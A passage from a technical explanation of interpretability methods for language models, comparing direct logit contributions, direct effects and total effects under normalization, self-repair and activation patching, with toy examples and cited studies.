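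Since $r$ is the sum of the components' outputs, the squared scale in RMSNorm is

$$s^2=\frac1n\Big(\sum_a |x_a|^2+2\sum_{a<b}x_a\cdot x_b\Big)+\varepsilon$$

The squared length of the residual stream contains a term for every pair of components. Two outputs that point the same way lengthen the stream more than two at right angles, and two that point in opposite directions partly cancel. A component's effect on the normalization scale therefore depends on what the other components produced.

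### A worked example with two components

Suppose the residual stream has two entries and two components, P with output (3, 0) and Q with output (0, 4). The network adds them to get (3, 4), divides by the vector's length, which is 5, and gets (0.6, 0.8). The log-odds of "Yes" against "No" is five times the first entry, or 3. (Dividing by the length instead of the root mean square changes the result only by a constant factor, $\sqrt2$ for two entries, which the weights can absorb.)

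With the scale fixed at 5, P's direct contribution is 5 × 3/5 = 3, and Q's is 0. But if we remove Q and recompute, the stream is (3, 0) with length 3, so the normalized vector is (1, 0) and the log-odds rises to 5. Q therefore lowers the odds of "Yes" from 148 to 1 down to 20 to 1, and its direct effect is −2. Removing P instead leaves (0, 4) and log-odds of 0, so P's direct effect is 3. The direct contributions add up to 3, the full log-odds, but the direct effects add up to 1.

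P's bar also depends on Q. With the same output of (3, 0), P would have a bar of 5 if Q produced nothing and 1.9 if Q produced (0, 7.2).

With a fixed scale, a component can also have a nonzero bar when its direct effect is zero. Suppose a third component supplies (0.6, 0.8) of the stream, and P and Q supply correspondingly less. This component points in the same direction as the stream and has a bar of 0.6. Removing it leaves (2.4, 3.2), which still normalizes to (0.6, 0.8), so its direct effect is zero.

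A short formula covers all these cases. Write $L$ for the log-odds, $c$ for a component's direct contribution, and $k$ for the scale with the component divided by the scale without it. Removing the component subtracts $c$ from the log-odds and multiplies what is left by $k$. Leaving aside LayerNorm's offset, which the scale does not affect,

$$\text{direct effect}=L-k(L-c)=c-(k-1)(L-c)$$

The last term is the gap between the two measures, and it grows with the log-odds that the *other* components supply. For Q, $k$ is 5/3 and the other component supplies all 3 nats, so the gap is 2. Even for a component that barely changes the scale, the gap can give the two measures opposite signs. In a decision with log-odds of 10, a component that lengthens the stream by 2 percent and has a bar of +0.1 has a direct effect of about −0.1.

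### The size of the gap in real models

Baroni and colleagues measured this gap in GPT-2 Small, an early language model with 124 million parameters. Using 1,000 passages of 512 tokens, they computed each attention head's direct contribution to the logit of the correct next token and its direct effect on that logit. The average difference between the two was 49 percent of the average size of the direct effects, with a 95 percent confidence interval from 30 to 66 percent. By the same measure, the gap for P and Q is 40 percent.

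The formula suggests how a typical error could be so large. When many heads contribute, most bars are small compared with the total. A small change in scale multiplies the whole total, so the resulting error can be large compared with most bars. However, the error was measured on single logits, so it includes changes that raise or lower every token's logit by the same amount. The typical error for the log-odds between two answers could be higher or lower.

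Newer models have the same dependence, sometimes in a stronger form. In many language models, a few entries of the residual stream are far larger than the rest and largely determine the scale. *Massive Activations in Hybrid Linear Attention Large Language Models* (2026) reports an experiment that set four such entries to zero at the input of every full-attention layer in a 340-million-parameter model. The average score on four tasks fell from 28.9 to 4.5 percent when the scale was recomputed, but only to 15.2 percent when the scale was held at its previous value. On one task, rescaling caused almost all of the drop, with the score falling from 30.5 to 2.3 percent under the new scale but only to 29.7 percent under the old one. These normalizations are inside the network rather than at its end, but the arithmetic is the same.

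Some designs, such as OLMo-2 and OLMo-3, add more shared scales by normalizing the output of each attention or MLP layer before adding it to the stream. A head's contribution then depends on the other heads in its layer as well as on the final scale. *Calibrating Interpretability Instruments Before Trusting Their Verdicts* (2026) reports that a sum over the components of OLMo-3-7B-Instruct without this normalization came to 3.05 times the true value of the stream's projection onto a direction associated with refusing requests. Multiplying each output by its layer's actual gain and scale brought the ratio to 0.9999. The corrected sum is exact only if these extra scales are held fixed along with the final one.

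The final scale doesn't always matter much. *Shared relations, specific choices* (2026) reports an effect that was positive in a Qwen2.5 model and negative in a Llama 3.2 model, and both signs stayed the same when the final scale was frozen. One MLP layer in the Qwen model and one attention layer in the Llama model each had a direct contribution whose sign was opposite to that of its measured influence on the answer. Freezing the final scale would not correct a chart of either model's contributions if these mismatches arise earlier in the network.

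### Neurons that change only the confidence

Stolfo, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *Confidence Regulation Neurons in Language Models*, found real neurons that do nearly the same thing as component Q, which produces a large output that favors neither answer. These confidence neurons, which some papers call entropy neurons, sit in the last MLP layer and have unusually large output weights. Their outputs point in directions that overlap with almost no token's unembedding direction, so they barely change the logits directly. About a dozen of the 768 dimensions in GPT-2 Small's stream have almost no effect on any logit.

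An output in those directions increases the norm of the residual stream, so the final normalization scales down everything else in the stream. All the logit differences shrink by nearly the same factor, which leaves the ranking of the tokens almost unchanged but makes their probabilities more equal.

To test this mechanism, Stolfo and colleagues replaced a neuron's activation with its average value and measured how much the model's loss changed, once with the scale recomputed and once with the scale held fixed. For 100 randomly chosen neurons, the two measurements did not differ significantly. For six confidence neurons, the loss changed much less with the scale fixed, in some cases by a small fraction of the change with the scale recomputed. They found similar neurons in Pythia, Phi-2, Gemma 2B and Llama-2-7B.

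The strongest such neuron in GPT-2 Small appears to work as a hedge. It slightly increases the model's loss on correct predictions but limits the loss on confidently wrong ones. Stolfo and colleagues also gave the model 100 tokens of text followed by the same 100 tokens. The neuron became much more active on the second copy, which is easy to predict. When they capped its activation at its average on the first copy, the entropy of the predictions (a measure of how widely the model spreads its probability over tokens) fell by up to 70 percent. The neuron was therefore greatly reducing the model's confidence on this text, even though its bar in a chart of direct contributions would be close to zero.

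Confidence neurons persist through the training that turns a raw language model into a chatbot. *How Post-Training Reshapes LLMs* (2025) compares the ten strongest candidates before and after this training and finds a large overlap, with similar weights. The two versions still differ in confidence, so something other than these neurons must account for the difference.

Stolfo and colleagues also found token frequency neurons, which change the model's confidence in a way a chart can show. These neurons raise or lower each token's logit in proportion to the logarithm of the token's frequency. This shifts the log-odds between two answers by a multiple of the log ratio of their frequencies, as a prior based on token frequency would. In Pythia-410M, though, the model otherwise favors common tokens too much, so one of these neurons brings the predictions closer to the overall token frequencies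 by suppressing common tokens. Its bar would therefore have the opposite sign to the frequency prior.

The zero bar of a confidence neuron has a close parallel in the theory of evidence. Suppose a witness's identification of a suspect has a likelihood ratio of 4 (6 decibans), which drops to 2 (3 decibans) if the witness was not wearing glasses. The missing glasses have no weight on their own, since they are equally likely whether the suspect is guilty or innocent. If a juror hears about the glasses first, they count for 0 decibans and the identification for 3. If the juror hears the identification first, it counts for 6 and the missing glasses for −3.

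P and Q behave the same way. Counting Q first gives 0 for Q and 3 for P, while counting P first gives 5 for P and −2 for Q. The fixed-scale chart matches the first order, so Q's bar shows Q's contribution by itself and P's bar shows P's contribution given Q. The fifth premise requires every bar to be the weight of a component's output taken alone, which would make P's bar 5 instead of 3.

### The case for a fixed scale

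In *Dictionary Learning Improves Patch-Free Circuit Discovery in Mechanistic Interpretability*, He, Ge and colleagues (2024) traced the computations of a small transformer that predicts legal moves in Othello, and treated the standard deviation in LayerNorm as a constant. They give the usual defense, which is that treating it as a constant makes LayerNorm linear and leaves the computed result unchanged, because the constant is the number the network actually divided by on the given input.

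A fixed scale also preserves the ratio between any two bars, because it divides every bar by the same number. In the chart for the question about 91 and 7, the late heads' bar is 3.2 times the size of the middle heads' bar, and that ratio would be the same however long the other components made the stream. An analyst can therefore ignore the scale when working out which components push hardest toward "Yes" on one prompt.

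This works only within a single forward pass, because the scale differs from prompt to prompt. In Rana's experiment with forbidden words, the last MLP layer contributed +9.7 when the model obeyed the ban and +12.4 when it failed. The same layer output would produce both contributions if the final scale, which divides the output, were 22 percent smaller in the failures. The contributions alone don't show whether the layer's output or the scale changed, so anyone comparing prompts should report the scale as well.

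The second premise is true of the numbers before the division, which are 15 for P and 0 for Q. Each depends only on one component's output. But they are not in nats, and they become log-odds only after division by a number that all the components determine. This hardly matters for ranking components, but it does matter for a claim that the late heads supplied 1.6 nats of evidence, because confidence neurons could have made the same output contribute 1 nat or 3.

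### Keeping normalization in the calculation

Several methods let the scale vary. The simplest multiplies each component's output by the gradient of the log-odds, which is the rate at which the log-odds responds to a small change in the stream. Lengthening the whole stream has no effect after normalization, apart from the tiny constant $\varepsilon$, so the gradient has no component along the stream. *Gated Normalization Removal and Scale Anchoring in Pre-Norm Transformers* (Kanavalau, Amo Alonso and Lall, 2026) proves this in a different context. The terms must therefore add up to zero on every prompt, so they can't divide up the total. For P and Q they are +1.92 and −1.92. These are correct as rates, since making Q's output 1 percent larger lowers the log-odds by about 0.019, but they don't account for the 3 nats.

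Trędowicz, Kubaty and colleagues (2026) encountered this problem in *READ* while explaining a video classifier. Using the classifier's own weights with the scale fixed reproduced the logit exactly, but 32 to 44 percent of the weight direction was parallel to the stream and had no influence on the result. A gradient at the final state was a poor substitute because the contributions were too large. The median layer moved the stream by 24 percent of its length, and the first layer moved it by 97 percent.

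They therefore averaged the gradient along the straight line from the stream before a layer to the stream after it. Multiplying this average by the layer's output gives the exact change in the normalized logit between those two points. In the example, if P comes before Q, the log-odds goes from 0 to 5 and then to 3. (The starting value of 0 is a convention, since an empty stream has no direction.)

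| Method | P | Q | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed scale | 3 | 0 | 3 |
| Remove and recompute | 3 | −2 | 1 |
| Gradient at the final state | 1.92 | −1.92 | 0 |
| Before and after, P first | 5 | −2 | 3 |
| Before and after, Q first | 3 | 0 | 3 |

The before-and-after method shows the influence of Q, and its contributions still sum exactly, but the credit each component gets depends on the order in which components are added. Layers have a natural order, but heads in the same layer don't, so the analyst must choose an order for them or average over all possible orders, as Shapley values do.

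*IG-Lens* (Nguyen, 2026) applies the same idea to the probability of a token in a language model. The token's probability is read out after each of several selected layers, using the model's final normalization, unembedding and softmax. A layer's score is the change in probability since the previous selected layer. The scores sum exactly to the final probability minus a baseline, the probability read out from the average state over all positions in the text.

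When Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct named the capital of Vietnam, it produced "Hanoi" as two tokens, "H" and "anoi". For "anoi", layer 16 raised the probability by 0.59, layers 14 and 15 by 0.18 and 0.19, and layers 12 and 13 by almost nothing. For the word "capital" in the same sentence, layer 12 received a score of 0.96, but it was the lowest layer selected, so its score includes the effect of everything below it.

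IG-Lens is named after integrated gradients, a method that adds up gradients along a path. In IG-Lens the integral reduces to a subtraction, so each score after the first is the difference between two successive readings of the logit lens, an older technique that applies the model's last steps to an intermediate state. Nguyen criticizes these readings as biased, and subtracting one from another does not remove the bias.

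Using probability also makes the method less suited to studying evidence. In the P and Q example, P raises the probability of "Yes" from 50 to 99.3 percent and Q lowers it to 95.3 percent. Q divides the odds by more than seven, but its score is only −0.04. The subtraction works equally well with log-odds, which would give Q a score of −2. Even with log-odds, the method gives one score per selected layer instead of one per component, and it leaves out any effect a layer has by changing the input of later layers. Nguyen acknowledges this omission and has so far only proposed an experiment to test whether the scores predict the effect of removing a layer.

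*DeltaTrace* (Liang, Wu and colleagues, 2026) scores the words of a prompt with a method that includes normalization. It runs the model twice on the same response, once with the original prompt and once with the words in question masked. For every operation in the network, it then uses rules to divide the actual change in output among the changes in input. When both inputs to a product change, each gets half of their joint effect. The word scores sum exactly to the change in the response's log-probability.

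In a comparison of seven methods on Qwen3-8B, deleting the words that DeltaTrace ranked highest lowered the response's score fastest on 10 of 13 tasks. The comparison did not include target propagation, which won the earlier tests that erase words. Still, the result suggests that a method can sometimes provide an exact sum and do well in such tests. The sum covers the difference between two prompts, so it explains how the words changed the score but not the score the response would have had anyway.

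### Models without normalization

Another approach is to change the model so that its normalization steps are linear. Baroni and colleagues did this by replacing the standard deviation in each LayerNorm with a constant, its average value at that point in the network. Replacing them all at once damaged the model irreparably, so they removed one normalization at a time, leaving the final one until last, and trained the model further between removals. They also added a penalty during training to keep the stream's scale similar at every position. For GPT-2 Small, the process took 300 training steps, or about 157 million tokens.

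In the resulting model, direct contributions and direct effects are identical, so the gap falls from 49 percent to 0. However, the model has a higher loss. The loss is the average of −log *p* over the tokens that actually came next, where *p* is the probability the model gave each one.

| Model | Loss after ordinary fine-tuning | Loss without LayerNorm | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Small | 3.013 | 3.080 | 0.067 |
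| GPT-2 Medium | 2.739 | 2.764 | 0.025 |
| GPT-2 Large | 2.624 | 2.638 | 0.014 |
| GPT-2 XL | 2.480 | 2.505 | 0.025 |

An increase of 0.067 nats means that the typical probability of the right token is 6 to 7 percent lower than before. On text from a different collection, the three smaller models were 0.08 to 0.10 nats worse than the originals, and longer training did not close the gap. GPT-2 XL's loss on single tokens also reached millions of nats in three of 10,000 passages, which contained characters missing from its fine-tuning text. Division by the scale prevents losses this large, because it fixes the length of the final vector and so limits the size of the logits.

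The models also became overconfident. In GPT-2 Medium, the average gap between the probability the model assigned to an answer and how often such answers were right rose from about 1.9 to 3.4 percentage points, and the entropy of the predictions fell from 2.86 to 2.53. Part of the reason is that confidence neurons no longer work. Disabling three of them lowered the entropy by more than 3 percent in the original GPT-2 Medium but had no effect in the version without LayerNorm. These neurons are not the full explanation, because when Baroni and colleagues disabled three of them in an ordinary fine-tuned GPT-2 Small, its entropy matched that of the version without LayerNorm, but the losses still differed by about 0.06.

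An exact chart of a model without LayerNorm describes a somewhat different network from the original. For example, the vector at the first position of a text grows to a length of about 3,600 in the original GPT-2 Medium but stays between 300 and 500 in the version without LayerNorm. Baroni and colleagues advise caution in using the models without LayerNorm as stand-ins for the originals.

Later work has made removing normalization more reliable, though mostly in small models. Kanavalau and colleagues phased it out while training models of 1 to 30 million parameters on simple stories. The loss rose by 0.7 to 1.5 percent when they kept the final normalization and by 0.8 to 1.8 percent when they removed that too. The final normalization is the hardest to remove because, without it, a model that already puts the right token ahead can reduce its loss just by lengthening the stream, so the logits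 keep growing. They prevented this by penalizing any departure from a target scale. With their method, GPT-2 XL without any normalization had an average loss of 2.65 on the text collection where the earlier version had averaged 130. Their most stable models kept the final normalization, however, so the bars in a chart of contributions would still depend on one another.

*Towards Verifiable Transformers* (2026) reports a smaller effect in a model the size of GPT-2 Small with a modified form of attention. Replacing all 25 of its normalizations with fixed linear steps raised the loss by only 0.009 nats. Researchers also train small models without normalization from the start to get cleaner charts. In one such study, *Sparsity Moves Computation* (2026), the same patterns appeared in models with RMSNorm, but the differences between designs were smaller. Charts from models without normalization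 may therefore exaggerate how much designs differ in ordinary models.

Some newer designs replace normalization with a curved function that acts on each entry of the stream separately. *Stronger Normalization-Free Transformers* (2025) describes two such functions, Dynamic Tanh and an improved successor called Derf. Both remove the shared scale, but components that add to the same entry still affect one another. For example, tanh turns an input of 1 into 0.76 and an input of 2 into 0.96. If two components each add 1 to an entry that is otherwise 0, either alone would produce 0.76, but adding the second raises the output by only 0.20.

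Removing LayerNorm also did not make attribution patching more accurate, although many researchers had blamed LayerNorm for the method's errors. Attribution patching uses gradients to estimate what would happen if a component's output were replaced with its output from another prompt. It is faster than making the replacement, but often inaccurate. Baroni and colleagues compared the estimates with the real results on 480 prompts in which GPT-2 Small must choose the right person's name, making the replacements in the residual stream before each layer. The average improvement without LayerNorm was −0.026, with a standard deviation of 0.082 across layers. The errors probably come from the other nonlinear steps between the replacement and the answer, in the attention heads and neurons of later layers.

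## What a component adds compared with what it causes

Removing LayerNorm makes direct contributions equal direct effects, but later layers still take the outputs of earlier layers as input. Altering one component can therefore change the outputs of components in later layers. The third premise, that a bar measures what the component did to the decision, doesn't account for those changes.

### Three quantities in one small network

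To illustrate the problem, suppose that P now runs after Q in the network with components P and Q. P multiplies the second entry of the stream by 3/4 and adds the result to the first. Q still writes (0, 4), so P still writes (3, 0). As before, the log-odds of "Yes" is five times the first entry of the stream after division by the stream's length.

| Quantity | What the analyst does | P | Q | Sum |
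|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct contribution | Splits the final log-odds, with the scale fixed at 5 | 3 | 0 | 3 |
| Direct effect | Takes the output out of the final stream and recomputes the scale | 3 | −2 | 1 |
| Total effect | Removes the output where it arises and lets later components respond | 3 | 3 | 6 |

If Q writes nothing, P has nothing to read and writes nothing either, so the log-odds falls from 3 to 0. The decision therefore depends entirely on Q, even though Q's bar is zero and its direct effect is negative. The total effects add up to 6, twice the log-odds, because the same 3 nats are counted for both P and Q.

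In a real chart, many components have no bar at all. McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023), in *The Hydra Effect*, point out that an output can reach the logits directly only from the last position of the prompt. Everything computed at earlier positions must pass through an attention head first. In the question about 91 and 7, whatever the network works out at the position of "91" gets no bar, however much the answer depends on it. Even at the last position, McGrath and colleagues found that early layers had large total effects and almost no direct contribution. (Their paper and several others use "direct effect" for what is here the direct contribution.)

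### Components that cancel each other

A component can also have a large bar and a small total effect. *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models* (Rushing and Nanda, 2024) gives the example of an early component that raises a logit and a later one that reads this output and subtracts 70 percent of it. If the early component adds 1 nat, the bars are +1 and −0.7. Removing the early component also removes the subtraction, so the log-odds falls by only 0.3, apart from any change in scale.

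Janiak, Rager and colleagues (2023), in *An Adversarial Example for Direct Logit Attribution*, found that later heads in GELU-4L, a four-layer transformer, remove most of what one first-layer head writes. On 300 random samples of the model's training text, they measured how much of each component's output remained in the residual stream at later layers. The first-layer head's output was still intact after the second layer. In the third layer, six of the eight heads wrote in the opposite direction and removed a median of 90.7 percent of it.

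The six heads might have been responding to something in the text that the first head had also read. To rule this out, Janiak and colleagues subtracted the first head's output from the information that the six heads copy. With this change, 91 percent of the first head's output remained after the third layer's attention heads, compared with 12 percent in a normal run.

The next comparison used the model's top two predictions at every position in 30 samples. The first head's direct contribution correlated at −0.70 with the part of the six heads' contribution that came from reading the first head's output. On average, the six heads canceled about 61 percent of the first head's direct contribution.

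Four hand-written prompts show how this can mislead. After "It's in the cupboard, either on the top or on the", the model predicts "bottom", and the first head has a positive bar for "bottom" against "top". Janiak and colleagues replaced the head's input with 300 unrelated texts, and the bar hardly changed. On each prompt, the bars of the four other heads that contributed most changed greatly under the same treatment. An output that is the same for every text has a likelihood ratio of 1, so it provides no evidence, even though its bar is positive. Janiak and colleagues chose the four words, such as "bottom", because the head's output happened to point toward them, so the prompts show that the error can occur but not how often.

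Partial cancellation is widespread in larger models. *LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other* (Patrawala, Feng and colleagues, 2026) compared the outputs of different layers over about 100,000 tokens. In five of seven model families, including Llama 3, Gemma and Qwen2, the outputs of neighboring layers had an average cosine similarity of about −0.2. If two vectors with that similarity have equal length, the second removes a fifth of the first. Layers further apart did not oppose each other on average, and neither did neighboring layers in GPT-2 or Microsoft's Phi models.

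When Patrawala and colleagues doubled one layer's output, the next layer opposed it more strongly, so the opposition is at least partly a response to that layer. Among the fifty strongest directions in a layer's output, which together accounted for at least 15 percent of its variance, the next layer canceled some almost completely and strengthened others by about half. These measurements concern whole vectors, mostly in the first two thirds of the network, so we can't use them to work out how many nats cancel when we compare two particular answers.

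Adding the bars of a component and its erasers would give the net contribution, but the analyst has to know which bars belong together. A negative bar alone doesn't identify an eraser. *From Early Encoding to Late Suppression* (2026) reports that when Qwen2.5-3B counts characters, its last two layers push down the correct answer. The last layer's attention heads take away about 9 percent of the probability and its MLP layer another 8. These layers may be a counterexample, because a layer-by-layer reading can't establish whether they are responding to the earlier support for the right count or to something else.

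### Compensation after removal

McGrath and colleagues found that removing a layer from Chinchilla 7B, a language model from Google DeepMind, usually lowered the logit of the model's preferred answer by less than the layer's direct contribution to it. This held for most layers and prompts. They had expected a drop at least as large as the direct contribution, because removing a layer also changes the input to later layers. They used 1,209 factual prompts, such as one about the sport that Honus Wagner played, and removed a layer by replacing its output with its output from other prompts, a form of activation patching.

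Later layers compensated in two ways. When McGrath and colleagues removed the output of attention layer 18, attention layer 20 contributed more. They named this the Hydra effect, after the monster that grows new heads. Late MLP layers that normally lower the preferred answer's logit also lowered it less. These responses were strongest in the middle layers, where they restored about 70 percent of the lost logit. DeepMind had trained this model without dropout, a method that randomly switches off parts of a network during training, so dropout can't explain these backups, as had been suggested for earlier ones.

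Rushing and Nanda looked for the same effect in single heads on ordinary text. If a head contributes 0.5 directly to a logit, but replacing its output lowers that logit by only 0.2, they count the other 0.3 as self-repair. They found self-repair in the later layers of several model families, including on a million tokens of Pythia-1B's training data. It was rarely complete and varied greatly from one token to the next. On some tokens, replacing a helpful head's output even raised the logit of the correct word.

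Part of the repair happens without any later component responding, because removing a head usually shortens the residual stream vector and the final normalization then scales up what remains. Rushing and Nanda estimate that this makes up for around 30 percent of a head's direct contribution, though they treat the figure as rough. Neurons that had been subtracting from the head's contribution also subtracted less after the head was removed. In Llama-7B, the most responsive of the 11,008 neurons in the last MLP layer made up for a tenth of one head's contribution in over 40 percent of cases. In the smaller model where they checked, the most responsive neuron varied with the prompt.

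McGrath and colleagues use two toy networks to show that removal can't distinguish erasure from backup. With an early component that writes +1 in both, the networks behave as follows:

| Network | Early bar | Late bar | Log-odds | Log-odds without the early component |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The late component erases the early one | +1 | −1 | 0 | 0 |
| The late component is a backup | +1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |

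The early component's total effect is zero in both networks. In the first, it has no influence on the answer. In the second, it supplies the whole answer, but another component would have supplied it if the early one hadn't. The chart of direct contributions distinguishes the two cases.

### Compensation in larger models

Gupta, Kukreja and colleagues (2026), in *When Bigger Becomes Brittle*, measured compensation in six Pythia models with 410 million to 12 billion parameters. They used the sentences about Mary and John, in which the model must name the person mentioned only once. They removed heads that retrieve the right name from the text and then accounted for the resulting fall in log-odds exactly:

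$$H=D-R-B-N$$

Here $H$ is the fall in the log-odds and $D$ is the direct contribution of the removed heads. $R$ is the reduction in how much certain later heads lower the log-odds of the right name. $B$ is the net change in the contributions of all the other heads and MLP layers, and $N$ is the effect of the new normalization scale. In GPT-2 XL, removing the ten strongest retrieval heads caused 0.97 nats of repair, of which 0.32 came from $R$, 0.51 from $B$ and most of the rest from $N$.

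The table shows what happened when Gupta and colleagues removed roughly the same direct contribution from each Pythia model. For the last column, they also froze the outputs of the heads that normally compensate for the removal, keeping them at their original values.

| Model | Direct contribution removed (nats) | Fall in log-odds | Fall with the compensating heads held fixed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 410M | 0.80 | −0.07 | 0.73 |
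| 1B | 0.80 | −0.23 | 0.82 |
| 1.4B | 0.76 | −0.03 | 0.46 |
| 2.8B | 0.89 | 0.48 | 1.77 |
| 6.9B | 0.83 | 0.56 | 0.91 |
| 12B | 0.85 | 0.58 | 1.02 |

In the three smaller models, the log-odds ended up slightly higher than before the removal. In the three larger ones, more than half of the loss reached the output. One reason is that the smallest model normally lowers the log-odds of the correct name by about 1.1 nats and the largest by only 0.2, so the smallest can offset more of the loss by reducing this suppression.

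So total effects come closer to direct contributions in the larger models, at least on this task, though their later heads can still respond to a removal. In the 12-billion-parameter model, the direct contributions of the other heads rose by a net 0.07 nats after the removal, but preventing the most responsive of them from adjusting lowered the log-odds by another 0.30 nats. Some of their effect must have passed through later components, or changes in other heads must have offset it in the sum. Even the changes in direct contributions are therefore a poor guide to the effect of a response.

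Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026) argue in *Every Ablation Is a Dose* that the replacement for a damaged component was there all along, although the term "self-repair" suggests that the network detects the damage and switches the replacement on. They asked four models with seven to nine billion parameters to judge pairs of true and false statements that differ in a single fact. In each model, one or two neurons accounted for 53 to 57 percent of the preference for the right verdict. They then moved these core neurons in steps from their normal activation toward their activation on the opposite statement, and measured the influence of 81 later units at each step.

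For 68 of the 81, the influence changed roughly linearly, and 52 of those moved against the core neurons. A backup that acts only after a failure would instead stay flat and then jump. The opposition seems to be present all along and to weaken as the core signal weakens. The new normalization scale explained at most 4.5 percent of the responses checked, far less than Rushing and Nanda's rough figure for single heads.

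*Conditional Co-Ablation* (2026) reports a similarly gradual response in GPT-2 Small on the Mary and John task. As the main name-copying heads were turned down in four equal steps, the damage from also removing a backup head rose from 0.047 to 0.062, 0.076, 0.090 and 0.104. The backup heads were already contributing a little before the main heads were turned down.

Backup isn't universal, however. *Where Animacy Lives in Large Language Models* (2026) deleted the circuit that handles whether something is alive, then searched for a second one. The search found no compact replacement in any of four models, although it could have missed a replacement spread over many small connections.

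### Attribution graphs

Direct contributions ignore indirect paths, so an obvious remedy is to trace those paths. *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey et al., 2025) presents a method for doing this, developed at Anthropic, which produces an attribution graph.

Ameisen and colleagues first train a second network, a cross-layer transcoder, to imitate the MLP layers. Only a small fraction of its features are active on any one token. Each feature reads the stream at one layer and can write to the outputs of that MLP layer and all later ones. For a particular prompt, they then fix the attention weights and normalization scales at their values from the real run. They also add an error term wherever the transcoder's output differs from the real MLP output.

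With those quantities fixed, the influence of one feature on another is linear. If $a_s$ is the activation of feature $s$ and $w_{s\to t}$ the combined weight of all the direct routes from $s$ to feature $t$, the edge between them is

$$A_{s\to t}=a_s\,w_{s\to t}$$

The edges into a feature add up to its total input, which determines whether and how strongly it activates. Other edges lead to the logits. An analyst can therefore start from an answer and work backward through the features that promoted it, then the features that activated those, and so on back to the words of the prompt.

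In one example, the model completes the acronym in "The National Digital Analytics Group (N" with "DAG". The three main paths in the graph start at "Digital", "Analytics" and "Group", pass through features for the first letter of each word, and end at a feature that promotes "DAG". A chart of direct contributions would show that final feature but not the paths leading to it.

For P and Q, a graph would have an edge of 3 from Q to P and another of 3 from P to the log-odds, so it would show Q's contribution, which Q's bar does not. But the graph doesn't divide the log-odds among components, because the same 3 nats pass through both. It is also reliable only while the quantities it holds fixed don't change. For example, halving Q's output would also halve P's, so the stream would point in the same direction and the log-odds would stay at 3. The graph would predict 1.5 because it treats the scale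 as frozen.

Fixed attention weights leave a larger gap, as they do in methods that score the words of a prompt, because the graph can't show why a head read from one word and not another. "National" has almost no influence in the acronym graph, and Ameisen and colleagues suspect that it matters mainly by directing attention. The graph also misses the part of self-repair that comes from changes in attention. In the Mary and John task, the heads that push down the right name find it by reading what the retrieval heads wrote, according to earlier work that Gupta and colleagues describe. Without the retrieval heads' output, those heads spread their attention over both names.

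Graphs also leave part of the computation unexplained. When the largest transcoder for an 18-layer model replaced the MLP layers without error terms, the resulting model predicted the same next token as the original on only 50 percent of test prompts. These were moderately hard prompts, which the original got right with less than 80 percent confidence. Adding the error terms makes the outputs match exactly, but no edges lead into an error term, so any path traced back to one stops there. A full graph can have millions of edges, so Ameisen and colleagues prune it, which typically removes nine tenths of the nodes and a fifth of the behavior the graph explains.

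An exact match on one prompt doesn't prove that the two networks work the same way, so Ameisen and colleagues also changed features in the original model. The effects qualitatively matched the graph's predictions, with some deviations. Later work has made the method easier to use, but it still doesn't explain how the attention weights are computed. The open-source library described in *CLT-Forge* (2026) keeps the nonlinear steps frozen. *Circuit Tracing in Vision-Language Models* (2026) extends the method to models that process images, but holds the same attention weights and scales fixed. Another open-source tool, *circuit-tracer*, lets users set features to chosen values and see whether the output changes as the graph predicts.

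### Removal as the standard

Intervention is the final test in these checks, as it is in most of the field. A bar or a path is a claim about what influenced the answer, and changing the component tests that claim on the real network. The total effect is the right measure for some purposes, such as deciding whether to compress a set of heads. Gupta and colleagues stored the weights of ten retrieval heads in Pythia-410M at low precision, as companies do to make models cheaper to run, using a deliberately crude method. The heads' direct contribution fell by 1.70 nats, but the total effect was a drop of only 0.54 in the log-odds.

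Rushing and Nanda add that researchers can usually still identify the important components by removing them. A few components matter far more than the rest, and the model usually compensates only partly for a removal, so even a much reduced effect is noticeable.

One objection to removal is that it can create combinations of internal activity that no input would produce. The network wasn't trained on such combinations, so its response may reveal little about how it normally works. Replacing an output with zeros is the most drastic choice. For one head in Pythia-160M, on the tokens where it contributed most, using zeros shortened the residual stream vector every time, while using an output from other text did so 91 percent of the time. An output from a different prompt is at least one the head actually produces, though it may not fit with the rest of the network's activity.

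The choice of replacement also determines how much is removed. On Ahmad and colleagues' scale, a core neuron's normal activation is +1 and its activation on the opposite statement is −1. An activation of zero falls at a different point on that scale for each pair of statements, so two researchers who both say they removed the neuron may have changed its activation by quite different amounts.

An analyst can patch a component's output from a contrasting prompt into the normal run, or patch its normal output into a run on the contrasting prompt. The two directions measure different effects. Suppose that either of two heads can supply 2 nats, and the second contributes nothing if the first has already acted. Replacing the first head's output in the normal run leaves the log-odds unchanged, but restoring its normal output in the contrasting run raises them by 2 nats. If the two heads work only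 as a pair, replacing either one's output lowers the log-odds by 2 nats, and restoring either one alone has no effect.

Vaidyanathan, Arbour and colleagues (2026), in *The Curse of Multiple Mediators*, prove that the difference between the two results is always an interaction between the component and the rest of the network. The difference is small when the two prompts are nearly alike. On a task that changes one word from singular to plural, the two directions ranked GPT-2 Small's attention heads almost identically, with a correlation of 0.996. On the Mary and John task with unrelated names in the contrasting prompt, the correlation was 0.51 in GPT-2 Small and 0.15 in GPT-2 Medium.

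Because components interact, their individual effects also don't predict the effect of changing them as a group. Replacing the outputs of all 144 attention heads in GPT-2 Small lowered the log-odds of the right name by 3.68, while replacing only the 26 heads that researchers had identified as the circuit for this task lowered it by about 4.7. *What Can Activation Patching Actually Establish?* (2026) points out that patching a single head can't in general reveal whether its effect would hold if another head changed. Finding out requires further runs in which the other head changes too.

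### The question each quantity answers

Suppose the late heads in the chart about 91 and 7 have a direct contribution of +1.6 out of 2.0. This is their share when the final vector's preference for "Yes" is divided among the outputs that make it up. To measure their direct effect, we ask what the preference would have been if the last normalization had received everything except those heads' outputs. Wang and colleagues measured this kind of effect in their study of forbidden words.

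The total effect is how much the model's preference would change if the late heads had produced something else and the layers above them had reacted. It has no definite value until the analyst specifies the replacement output. The third premise implies a drop from 2.0 to about 0.4, but the chart's arithmetic doesn't support that prediction. Such a prediction is most plausible for components near the end of the network, where few layers remain to read or offset their output. In Chinchilla 7B, direct contributions correlated well with the results of removal only in the late layers. An engineer can reasonably use the bars to choose which late components to test first, but a small bar in an early layer is not a reason to skip testing that component.

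## Shapley values of the log-odds

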